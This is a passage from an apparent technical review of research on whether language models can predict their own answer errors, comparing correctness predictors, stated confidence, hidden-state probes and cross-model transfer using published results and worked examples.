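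A predictor that knows more of the answers can judge another model's answers more accurately. Suppose the predictor answers each four-option question itself and calls the target model right whenever their choices match. The target gets 70% of the questions right, the predictor gets 80%, and their mistakes are independent. The predictor's verdict is then correct on 84% of questions, made up of the 56% that both get right, the 24% that only the predictor gets right, and the 4% where they choose different wrong options. A predictor that gets only 60% of the questions right gives a correct verdict 68% of the time, which is worse than calling every answer right. If the target checks itself this way and repeats its original choice on every question, it approves all its answers and catches no errors.

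Including the name of the model that answered adds little to such a check. When the researchers trained the eight-model, answer-only predictor without the name, its AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, although its accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

Adding the full response improved accuracy by a further 5 points for the single-model predictor and 3 for the eight-model one. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to phrasing. Responses worded "I believe the answer is 4" may be wrong more often than those worded "4", and a predictor can learn this without any ability to do mathematics. In the battle example, a predictor relying on phrasing would give "probably around 1437" and "probably around 1441" the same low score, although only one date is wrong. Such a score changes with the wording of the response but doesn't measure whether the answer is correct.

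However, full responses to mathematics questions often include reasoning as well as phrasing, sometimes more than 1,000 tokens of it, and a knowledgeable predictor could find a mistake in a calculation. Some of the last gain may therefore come from checking content. Rewriting all the responses in one neutral style, with the reasoning intact, would help to separate the effect of checking content from the effect of phrasing.

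Past results can also help a predictor that already has the answer. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a response from Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, and asked for the probability that it was correct. They then added five similar questions that Gemma had already answered, with its responses and their grades. The AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.796 without any training. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit.

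An eight-model predictor trained on MMLU ranked Llama-3.1-8B's trivia answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia (AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.895), but its calibration error was much larger (0.105 compared with 0.023). Knowledge of the subject still seems to have helped it pick out wrong answers, but the error rates it had learned from MMLU probably no longer applied.

### Predicting one's own errors and another model's

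Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. The two models have the same number of layers and the same hidden size, so fine-tuning should affect them similarly.

| Predictor | Target | AUROC from question | AUROC with response | Gain |
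|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.041 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 | 0.122 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 | 0.075 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 | 0.052 |

Llama predicted its own correctness from the question alone with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues present these figures as evidence that Llama has no special knowledge of itself. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would be about as accurate. The two models' AUROCs, which this strategy could not inflate, are also nearly equal.

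Reading the same target's responses helped Qwen much more than Llama. Qwen is the stronger model, with 83.5% on MMLU, which fits the explanation that the gain depends on what the predictor knows. Each model also gained more from the other's responses than from its own, although the difference for Llama is small. One would expect this if a model tends to repeat its mistake when it checks its own answer.

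Among five smaller models with no training for the task, Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting whether each model's answers were correct, and it did worst on its own answers. Kapoor and colleagues similarly found that Mistral 7B predicted the errors of LLaMA-2 7B better than LLaMA-2 7B did. When the answer is visible, greater knowledge of the subject can outweigh any advantage a model has in predicting its own errors.

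The question-only results are consistent with a small self-advantage. Averaged over Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for cross-prediction. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found a gap of about the same size between two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data. They trained each model to predict its own P(IK) and the other's, and the average AUROCs were 0.868 and 0.855 respectively. Gaps this small may be noise, since two of Xiao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself also differ by about 0.01.

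Kadavath and colleagues also looked at the questions that only one of their two models answered correctly. The first model's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on the 650 questions that only it got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only the second got right. The second model's P(IK) averaged 0.477 on the 826 and 0.409 on the 650. Testing on questions where the models disagree is the main reply to Xiao and colleagues, because including the many questions on which two models agree can make a difference between them hard to see.

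### Whether stated confidence depends on the answer

Instead of training a predictor, a user can ask the model how confident it is in its answer. If the stated confidence reflects an assessment of the answer, it should change when the answer does. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes an earlier finding that a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and then, in a second attempt at the same question, a different answer with 95% confidence, even though both answers can't be that likely.

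Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested this directly. (This is not the Seo whose team built the sBERT classifier.) They sampled up to 30 answers to each question from the model, put each one after the question, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible confidence ratings. They then compared these probabilities for every pair of answers to the same question, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B, most values were close to zero, although some pairs differed much more. The researchers concluded that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer.

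Changing the answer may have little effect on a small model's confidence rating because the model nearly always gives the top rating. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage without further instructions. Some sampled answers may also have differed only in wording, which should not affect confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) separates these cases by measuring whether confidence is stable across answers with the same meaning and whether it differs between answers with different meanings.

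Confidence that ignores the answer could still reflect how risky the topic is, but in this study it hardly did. Before training, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.50 (chance) and 0.56 for three models on three datasets, so it barely predicted errors. A useful topic signal would have given a higher AUROC, at least on datasets whose topics vary in difficulty.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that the stated confidence of a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, depended strongly on the answer. This confidence was also more informative to begin with (AUROC 0.71). They selected cases in which the model was highly confident and replaced the network's representation of each answer token with an average from other cases. Confidence fell to the lowest category. Further experiments indicated that the network gathers information from the answer's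 tokens before anyone asks it for a rating.

Both results can be right. Blanking an answer leaves the model with nothing sensible to rate, so it can reasonably report low confidence even if it would rate any plausible answer the same. Seo, Lim and Kim swapped in plausible answers, which is closer to replacing 1437 with 1441. Running their test on Gemma 3 27B would show whether the disagreement comes from the model or from the method.

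*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-3B on questions the model had answered incorrectly. Replacing the wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer lowered the model's confidence. The study concluded that the part of the network that produces the confidence rating responds to the answer the model has committed to, but is largely insensitive to whether that answer is correct. In the battle example, the model might be more confident in 1437 than in 1452 just because it had chosen 1437 itself.

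*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) supports the same conclusion. In its experiment, four models answered a question and stated their confidence, then decided whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The calibrated probabilities of the models' answer tokens were more closely tied to correctness.

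Training can make stated confidence depend more on the answer. Seo, Lim and Kim took trivia questions that a model answered correctly with greedy decoding and paired a correct answer to each with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer higher confidence. One part of the training penalty is

penalty = max(0, δ − (μ_correct − μ_wrong))

where μ_correct and μ_wrong are the average confidence the model gives each answer and δ is the required gap. A topic or question signal gives both answers the same confidence, so it always incurs the full penalty δ. Each question also appears with one right and one wrong answer, so the training data contain no topics with more errors than others.

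The training raised the AUROC on ordinary questions:

| Model | TriviaQA | MMLU | LogiQA (logic questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.562 → 0.770 | 0.508 → 0.692 | 0.505 → 0.579 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.516 → 0.747 | 0.515 → 0.627 | 0.521 → 0.593 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.527 → 0.774 | 0.501 → 0.659 | 0.509 → 0.578 |

Merely instructing the models to consider their answers had little effect. The rise in AUROC doesn't by itself prove that the models had started to use the answer. ConfTuner, which trains stated confidence to match how often answers are correct, doesn't use paired answers, yet it scored higher than ADVICE on TriviaQA for Mistral and Gemma. Some of that performance could have come from learning about the questions. Seo, Lim and Kim therefore repeated their analysis of the network after training and reported that confidence depended more on the answer than before.

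Even so, the models may not have learned to judge truth. The researchers kept only questions that the model got right with greedy decoding, so the correct answer in the training data always matched the model's most probable answer. A model could therefore do well in training by giving high confidence to answers to which it assigns high probability and low confidence to the rest. These confidence scores would fail on questions where the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer. Adding such questions to the training data, with the true answer as the one to favour, would remove this shortcut.

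*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) proposed asking models for their confidence without an answer, to improve calibration. It tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Leaving out the answer may well make a model less overconfident, since models tend to find their own answers plausible, but the rating can then reflect only the question.

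## Whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model can

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned whole models to predict correctness and found that Llama and Qwen had no clear advantage in predicting their own errors. Researchers can make a similar comparison with hidden states by training two probes to predict the errors of the model that answers the questions, called the target. They train one probe on the target's own states and the other on the states of a second model that reads the same questions.

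If a second model's states predict the target model's errors as well as the target's own states do, both may be picking up difficulty that any capable reader could recognise, such as the obscurity of a battle. If the target's own states predict the errors better, they contain information specific to the target, but this may only reflect that it failed to retrieve a fact, not that it assessed an answer.

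*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes a similar point about introspection. It distinguishes privileged access, which is information an outside observer lacks, from second-order computation, in which a model represents its own processing instead of just carrying it out. A model can predict its own outputs better than an outside observer can without any second-order computation. In the battle example, a probe could detect the failed retrieval even if nothing else in the target represented it.

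### Public and private information

Ashuach and colleagues treat a hidden state as a combination of two parts:

hidden state ≈ public part ⊕ private part

The public part describes the question, including its domain and the kinds of names in it, and any model that reads the question could represent this information. The private part is specific to one model, and anything in it that predicts that model's correctness is privileged knowledge.

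The target models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered 4,000 factual questions from Mintaka and 10,000 each from TriviaQA and HotpotQA. It also attempted 10,000 competition problems from MATH and 1,000 school-level word problems from GSM1K. The models used greedy decoding throughout.

The researchers trained linear probes on the question's last token at every fifth layer. For each target model, they compared a probe trained on its own states with probes trained on the states of the other two models and on Qwen3-Embedding-8B. This embedding model is several hundred times larger than the sentence encoder Seo and colleagues used, so it should be harder to beat.

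On the full datasets, the target's own states did not consistently predict its errors better than other models' states did. For factual questions, they did slightly better than the embedding model's, but for two of the three targets they only matched those of the best other language model. In mathematics, the embedding model's states and the other language models' states predicted the target's errors as well as its own did.

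Gemma was the exception. Its own states predicted its factual errors slightly better than any other model's states did. But when one model's states were used to predict another model's errors, Gemma's usually did best, so it may simply represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that a tie on the full datasets is ambiguous because the models so often get the same questions right and wrong. If a probe on Gemma's states detects that Gemma has retrieved an answer, it can predict that Llama will probably get the question right too. Gemma's private information would then substitute for Llama's, and the two probes could tie even if Llama's states held private information.

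### Questions that divide the models

To remove this stand-in, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on disagreement subsets, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They still trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn the shortcut that the target fails whenever the other model succeeds.

On these subsets, the target's own states predicted its factual errors better than any other model's in all nine combinations of target and dataset. The researchers again found an advantage in all nine when they replaced the linear probes with small neural networks. In mathematics, the target's own states had no advantage.

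The paper reports the size of the advantage in two ways. One is the difference in AUROC between the target's own probe and the best outside probe. The other is the share of the outside probe's shortfall that the target's own probe makes up:

gap closed = (own AUROC − outside AUROC) / (1 − outside AUROC)

If the outside probe has an AUROC of 0.50 and the target's own probe has 0.525, the difference is 0.025 and the gap closed is 5%. The advantage of "about 5%" in the paper's introduction is the gap closed, so the difference in AUROC is about half as large.

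The table comes from a follow-up that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both a target and an outside source. Each cell gives the difference in AUROC on the disagreement subset, averaged over layers, followed by the gap closed.

| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023; 5.1% | +0.034; 6.8% | +0.025; 4.8% | −0.010; −3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032; 6.4% | +0.018; 3.5% | +0.020; 4.2% | −0.011; −1.8% |
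| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016; 3.2% | +0.015; 3.4% | +0.015; 3.4% | −0.004; −0.9% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000; −0.1% | +0.022; 4.1% | +0.015; 3.2% | −0.009; −2.0% |

With the larger model included, the advantage was still statistically significant for every target on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only for Llama on Mintaka. Qwen-3-32B had no advantage on the full factual datasets either, where its own states predicted its errors slightly worse than the best outside source did.

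These advantages are small, and the probes behind them were weak. The probes' AUROCs can be estimated from the table, because dividing the difference by the gap closed gives the outside probe's distance from a perfect score. On the factual disagreement subsets, the outside probes scored between about 0.46 and 0.56, and the targets' own probes between about 0.49 and 0.57. On the full factual datasets, both kinds scored between about 0.71 and 0.81. The target's own states are therefore of little use for predicting which of two models will be right when they disagree.

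Ashuach and colleagues attribute the low scores to these questions lying near the limits of what the models know, where success is less stable. There may also be a simpler reason. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly are its ability divided by the question's difficulty, and that two models succeed or fail independently on questions of the same difficulty. With abilities a and b and difficulty d,

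P(only the target is right) / P(only the other model is right) = (a/d) / (b/d) = a/b

Shared difficulty cancels out, so it doesn't help predict which model is right when they disagree. Under these assumptions, a score that measures only shared difficulty has an AUROC of 0.5 on the disagreement subset, however well it does on the full dataset.

### Where the advantage appears

On factual questions, the advantage was zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and then kept growing. At the best layer, the three smaller models had advantages of 0.03 to 0.08 in AUROC. Ashuach and colleagues consider the growth with depth consistent with memory retrieval, in which a model gathers what it knows about a subject as it processes the question. On MATH the difference stayed near zero at every depth, and on GSM1K the outside states predicted errors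 better at most depths.

The researchers also tested how much of the signal comes from the subjects a question mentions. They replaced each question with "This text discusses" followed by a list of the question's names and nouns. They gave this text to the target model and used a probe on its hidden states to predict whether the model had answered the original question correctly.

Averaged over the three models, the stripped text preserved the following shares of the original probe's AUROC above 0.5:

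| Dataset | Share preserved |
|---|---|
| Mintaka | 53.7% |
| TriviaQA | 75.0% |
| HotpotQA | 73.5% |
| MATH | 75.6% |

For GSM1K, the AUROC fell to about 0.49. Words like "savings account" are little help in judging how hard a word problem is, whereas "eigenvalue" in a MATH problem indicates an advanced topic.

Much of the factual signal thus comes from the names and nouns alone, without the question that connects them. This could be a topic signal, or a question signal based on how familiar a particular name is. It could also be public, because any reader can recognise a famous name, or private, because each model has its own gaps in knowledge. Repeating the test on the disagreement subsets would show whether the target's small advantage also comes from the names.

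### Could the selection create the advantage?

On a disagreement subset, the other model is wrong whenever the target is right, so any information in the other model's hidden states about its own success is misleading about the target's. A probe trained on those states will have learned to rely on this information, because the two models usually agreed in training. The outside probe could therefore do worse than the target's own probe on the subset even if the target's states contain no private information.

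Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, and that both can see whether a question looks easy or hard:

| Result | Looks easy | Looks hard |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 350 | 50 |
| Only the target right | 50 | 50 |
| Only the other model right | 50 | 50 |
| Both models wrong | 50 | 350 |

The target's hidden states contain only this public information. The other model's states also contain a private flag that shows whether it has retrieved the right answer. Training a probe on each model's states to predict the target's success gives these AUROCs:

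| Test questions | Target's own states | Other model's states |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| The 200 disagreements | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| The 500 the other model got right | 0.69 | 0.69 |

On the full set, the other model's states predict the target's errors better than the target's own states do, because the target is more likely to succeed when the other model succeeds. On the disagreements, the other model's states do far worse than chance, so the target appears to have a large advantage even though it has no privileged knowledge. If the two models swap roles, the model with the flag also has an advantage in predicting its own errors. An advantage for both models in a pair therefore shows only that at least one of them has private information.

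In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues consider a related objection, that difficult questions near the limits of a model's knowledge might change its hidden states in a way that favours its own probe. They reply that greater difficulty should harm all the probes equally, whereas the outside probes got much worse and the targets' own probes kept an advantage. This doesn't answer the objection about selection, because selection would also make the outside probes worse by more than the targets' own.

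The null result in mathematics is better evidence for their interpretation. Pairs of models disagreed on 25% to 30% of MATH problems, more often than on factual questions, yet selecting those problems gave the target no advantage. On GSM1K, the outside probes beat the three smaller targets' own probes by 0.09 to 0.145 at the best layer, though each subset had only 142 to 216 problems. So selecting disagreements evidently doesn't by itself favour the target.

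But the null result doesn't rule out the mechanism in the example, which works only if the other model's states contain private information about its own success. In mathematics, they may contain none at the last token of the question, because the model hasn't written its solution yet. On factual questions, where the answer is a few words long, the model could already have retrieved the answer, or failed to, by that token. The selection effect could therefore occur with factual questions and not with mathematics.

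In the example, the outside probe's score fell to 0.125. But for the three smaller targets on factual questions, the implied scores averaged about 0.52 for the outside probes and about 0.54 for the targets' own probes. If the outside probes were misled, either the effect was weak or something else in the states they read offset it.

A cleaner test would compare the probes separately on questions the other model got right and on questions it got wrong. Within each group, the other model's correctness would be the same for every question, so it could neither raise nor lower the outside probe's score. In the example, both probes then get the same score, as they should for a target with no private information.

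Even if selection accounts for part of the advantage, some of the models must have private information on factual questions, because the misleading effect requires it. The experiment doesn't show how much they have or whether every target has it. It also can't show that a model assesses its answers, because the probes produce only question signals.

### Difficulty for people and for the model

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) had language models attempt about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American secondary-school mathematics competition. The models tried each problem several times, and the researchers recorded how often they succeeded. Each problem also has a difficulty score calculated from students' results. The researchers then trained linear probes on the hidden states from before the model began its solution, one to predict the human difficulty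 score and another to predict the model's own success rate.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual values. It is 1 when both rank the problems in the same order and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI that lets users choose how much reasoning it does before answering.

| Model | Human difficulty | Model's own success rate |
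|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The hidden states were thus better at predicting which problems students find hard than which ones the model itself would fail. One reason may be that the model's success rates are noisier than the human scores. GPT-OSS-20B attempted each problem only five times, so its measured rate could take just six values, whereas the human scores come from large numbers of students.

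The states still contained information about the model beyond how hard the problems were for humans. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results predicted its successes better than the human scores did at every level of reasoning. But this only compares the probe with students' scores, and another language model might have predicted the same successes equally well. Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that it would in mathematics.

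More reasoning made the model's success harder for a linear probe to predict in advance. The researchers also tested whether probes could predict if the most common of five answers would be correct, using the MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025 problem sets. When GPT-OSS-20B switched from low to high reasoning, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high reasoning, so Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest the information is still there in a form that a linear probe can't read. However, the neural network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates on the AMC problems, with a correlation of only 0.11.

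Those AUROCs are also uncertain. At high reasoning, the model got 28 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 set right. If the three sets count equally in the average, a third of it depends on just two wrong answers.

The loss may have little to do with the hidden states. A baseline that used only the words of the AMC problems also got worse at predicting the model's success rate. Its correlation fell from 0.42 at low reasoning to 0.25 at high, about the same drop as the probe's. This is probably because longer reasoning leaves more of the outcome undecided when the model has only read the question. The model may correct an early misunderstanding or make a slip hundreds of tokens later, and no signal taken before the solution can reflect either.

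The length of the reasoning predicted failure poorly. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

These question signals were still useful for choosing between models. For each MATH problem, the researchers used predicted success and cost to choose among five models, counting GPT-OSS-20B's three reasoning levels as separate models. This matched the accuracy of always using high reasoning, at about 70% lower cost.

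### Reading the whole answer

A predictor that uses the states a model computes while answering can detect slips and corrections. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces one called Gnosis. It takes the final-layer hidden states for every token of the question and answer, and the attention maps, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Gnosis compresses these to a fixed size and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. It has about 5 million parameters, and the language model doesn't change.

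Gnosis predicted Qwen3-1.7B's errors with an AUROC of 0.95 on competition mathematics, 0.87 on TriviaQA and 0.80 on MMLU-Pro. A probe on only the final answer token scored 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, which judges answers from their text, scored 0.90 on mathematics, also below Gnosis.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an outside judge, beat Gnosis at judging Qwen3-1.7B's trivia answers (0.90 against 0.87) and GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics (0.92 against 0.85). Where Gnosis did better, its training on thousands of graded answers from the model it was judging may have helped, as well as its access to hidden states. A fairer comparison would give an outside judge the same training.

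Ghasemabadi and Niu also used the version of Gnosis trained on Qwen3-1.7B, without further training, to judge answers from larger models in the same family. The table compares its AUROC with that of a version trained on each larger model.

| Model that answered | Questions | Trained on that model | Trained on Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Mathematics | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | TriviaQA | 0.89 | 0.86 |
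| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | MMLU-Pro | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The implication depends on whose hidden states the transferred version reads, which is unclear from the paper's main text. If it reads the larger model's states, then models in the family represent likely errors in a similar way, and each could still have information about its own answers that the others lack. If Qwen3-1.7B reads the larger model's answer and Gnosis examines Qwen3-1.7B's states, then another model can detect most of these errors from the text. The second is more likely, because Gnosis takes hidden states of a fixed size and larger models usually have longer ones.

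The transfer worked best between models that write in a similar style. Ghasemabadi and Niu warn that it is less reliable between models that reason at length before answering and models that answer directly. Some of what Gnosis learned may therefore be specific to one writing style.

Other studies have applied one model's probe to another model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) converts hidden states into a form that different models can share. A probe trained on one model's partial solutions to MATH problems predicted whether another model's solution would be correct with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with about 0.82 for a probe trained on the model being tested. Probes transferred much less well in *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), where they were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common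 outcome.

A probe can transfer like this even when the information it reads is private. Two models might signal a failed retrieval in the same way but fail on different questions. The probe would work on both, yet neither model's states would predict the other's failures. To test for privileged knowledge, researchers have to use one model's states to predict another model's errors, as Ashuach and colleagues did.

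### Borrowing another model's record

An earlier experiment compared models through the data used to train them. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, taught Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat to decline questions it couldn't answer. They sampled ten of its answers to each TriviaQA question and counted the question as known only if all ten were correct. They then fine-tuned the model to give one of its correct answers to known questions and a standard refusal to the rest.

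To test whether the refusal data had to come from the model being trained, they also trained Llama on data built from the answers of Mistral-7B or Baichuan2-7B. The truthful rate in the table is the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or rightly declined to answer. The refusal rates are derived from the published results.

| Source of refusal data | Truthful rate | Unknown questions refused | Known questions refused |
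|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself | 74.8% | 84% | 43% |
| Mistral | 69.0% | 92% | 61% |
| Baichuan | 61.9% | 97% | 81% |

Cheng and colleagues concluded that a model needs refusal data based on its own knowledge, because otherwise it may learn to recognise patterns in the questions instead of drawing on that knowledge. But they noted that the borrowed datasets contained many refusals, which made Llama more likely to refuse in general. This could explain the lower truthful rates even if Llama was just as good at telling questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

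A rough calculation can separate the two effects. If the model refuses whenever an internal score passes some threshold, and the scores for known and unknown questions follow bell curves of equal width, the refusal rates imply AUROCs of about 0.80 with Llama's own data, 0.79 with Mistral's and 0.75 with Baichuan's. On these assumptions, Mistral's data hurt Llama mostly by making it refuse too often, while Baichuan's data also made it somewhat worse at telling known from unknown questions.

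A record of past results can also help predict errors without retraining. *Confidence Comes from Experience* estimates whether an answer is right by finding the 50 most similar tasks that the model attempted with similar stated confidence, and calculating how many it got right. Another model's record usually worked nearly as well, but failed where the two models erred on different tasks. Even when the estimate requires the model's own record, it doesn't require privileged access, because anyone with that model's graded answers can compute it.

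Models' statements about themselves show a similarly small self-advantage. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they would behave on particular test items, a broader task than predicting errors. When the study compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour, the predictions scored 0.27 against the model's own behaviour and 0.25 against that of other models. The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than its own prediction did (0.35 against 0.24), perhaps partly because averaging removes noise.

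## Testing on subjects the predictor was not trained on

Suppose researchers train a probe to predict errors in a model's answers about battles and ships, then test it on questions about composers. If the probe has learned only how often the model fails on each subject, it can't rank the composer questions by how likely the model is to get them wrong, and its AUROC on them should be about 0.5. A higher score means it learned something that also applies to composers.

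A probe that predicts errors on a subject it was not trained on may have learned to assess answers, or it may have learned to recognise how famous the person or thing in a question is. A probe that detects fame would probably do well on both the training subject and the new one without judging any answer. Interpreting a transfer test therefore requires knowing what information the probe had access to, especially whether it had access to the answer.

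### Holding out one topic at a time

An early version of this test used statements instead of questions. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on a model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Their 6,084 statements covered cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They used tables to write most of the true statements, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false versions by replacing the correct value with one from another row, such as 34. They trained the network on five topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each topic.

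About half the sentences were false, so a score based on the topic would have been right only about 50% of the time. Recognising hydrogen would not have helped, because hydrogen can appear in both true and false sentences. The network classified 83% of sentences correctly on average with the best layer of Llama-2-7b, and 71% with OPT-6.7b, an older model from Meta. A classifier trained on the output of BERT, a much smaller language model, reached only 54%, so cues in the wording alone were not enough to match these results.

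The network did less well on 245 sentences that OPT generated. Its best AUROC was 0.76, but its accuracy was only 64% because it classified too many sentences as true. Using some of these sentences to choose a better threshold raised the accuracy to 71%.

Later researchers questioned whether the network had learned to recognise truth. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found it failed on negated sentences after training only on affirmative ones. One would expect this if the network had learned whether a subject and a property go together. It would then classify the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is not 34" as false, because Hydrogen and 34 don't go together.

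In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original results but objected that many of the false sentences were absurd, such as the claim that the zebra uses flying for locomotion. They built a new test set whose true and false sentences seemed to have about the same probability under the model, and left out facts that the model appeared not to have learned. The table shows how accurately networks trained on the original sentences classified the original and new sentences, using the middle layer of Llama-2-7b.

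| Held-out topic | Original sentences | More plausible false sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 89% |
| Inventions | 89% | 79% |
| Chemical elements | 69% | 68% |
| Animals | 78% | 58% |
| Companies | 87% | 78% |

Average accuracy fell from 83% to 74%. The largest drop was for animals, although that set had only 116 sentences. So the network could still separate true sentences from plausible false ones, but some of its original accuracy had come from easy cases.

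Servedio and colleagues also tested answers that the models wrote themselves. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and kept those that the model got right about half the time. These questions all had nearly the same success rate, so neither a topic signal nor a question signal could help much. The best average accuracy was 59% for Llama-2-7b and 58% for OPT-6.7b.

They concluded that such probes are inadequate for judging a model's own output in realistic settings. This is probably too pessimistic for a monitor that handles all kinds of questions, because their selection removed the questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong. The selection does help test whether the probe assesses answers, and the result suggests that the answer signal was weak in these two models. The experiment provides little evidence about transfer between subjects, because the researchers held out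 one of 14 quiz websites at a time, and these websites presumably cover many of the same subjects.

### Probes that read the answer's own tokens

In a long reply, only a word or two may decide whether the answer is right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the hidden states at those words, which they call the exact answer tokens. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

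The researchers tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROCs for two of them on trivia, mathematics and Winobias, a set of sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. The last row uses the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, a score that needs no training on past errors. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting its scores to probabilities.

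| Score | Mistral: TriviaQA | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: maths | Llama 3: TriviaQA | Llama 3: Winobias | Llama 3: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last token of reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

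A probe at the end of the question can predict errors only from information about the question. Moving the probe to the exact answer raised the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.23, with the largest gains in mathematics. This is consistent with the network representing something about whether its answer is right. But the probe could also have learned that certain answers are usually wrong, which doesn't require comparing the answer with the question.

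Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. At first the transfer looked successful, since most AUROCs were above 0.5. However, they had scored each probe as

max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

so a probe with an AUROC of 0.35, which tends to rank wrong answers above right ones, counted as 0.65. No probe could score below 0.5. The researchers chose this measure to catch signals that reverse from one dataset to another. Someone using the probe would need graded answers from the new dataset to discover the reversal.

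Even with this allowance, the transferred probes rarely did better than the lowest logit in the answer. Orgad and colleagues concluded that the models have several "skill-specific" representations of truthfulness rather than a universal one. Probes did transfer among datasets that rely on recalling facts, such as TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, and among common-sense reasoning tasks. Transfer between trivia and mathematics depended on the direction, and the researchers could not explain why.

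The comparison shows that training a probe on one kind of task gives little advantage on another, but the probes may still have learned more than topics. The lowest logit changes with the answer, so a probe that performs only as well as the lowest logit on a new dataset may still be using a signal from the answer. The model may also have a shared representation of truth that these probes missed, since each probe was fitted to whatever worked best in its own training data.

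### A trivia probe that never sees an answer

The study that found the clearest transfer between factual subjects gave its probe no access to answers. *No Answer Needed* used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and took the hidden state at the last token of each question. For each model, the researchers averaged the hidden states for the questions it answered correctly (μ_true) and for those it answered incorrectly (μ_false). The difference between the averages defines a direction:

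w = μ_true − μ_false

The score for a new question with hidden state h is its position along that direction, measured from μ, the midpoint between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

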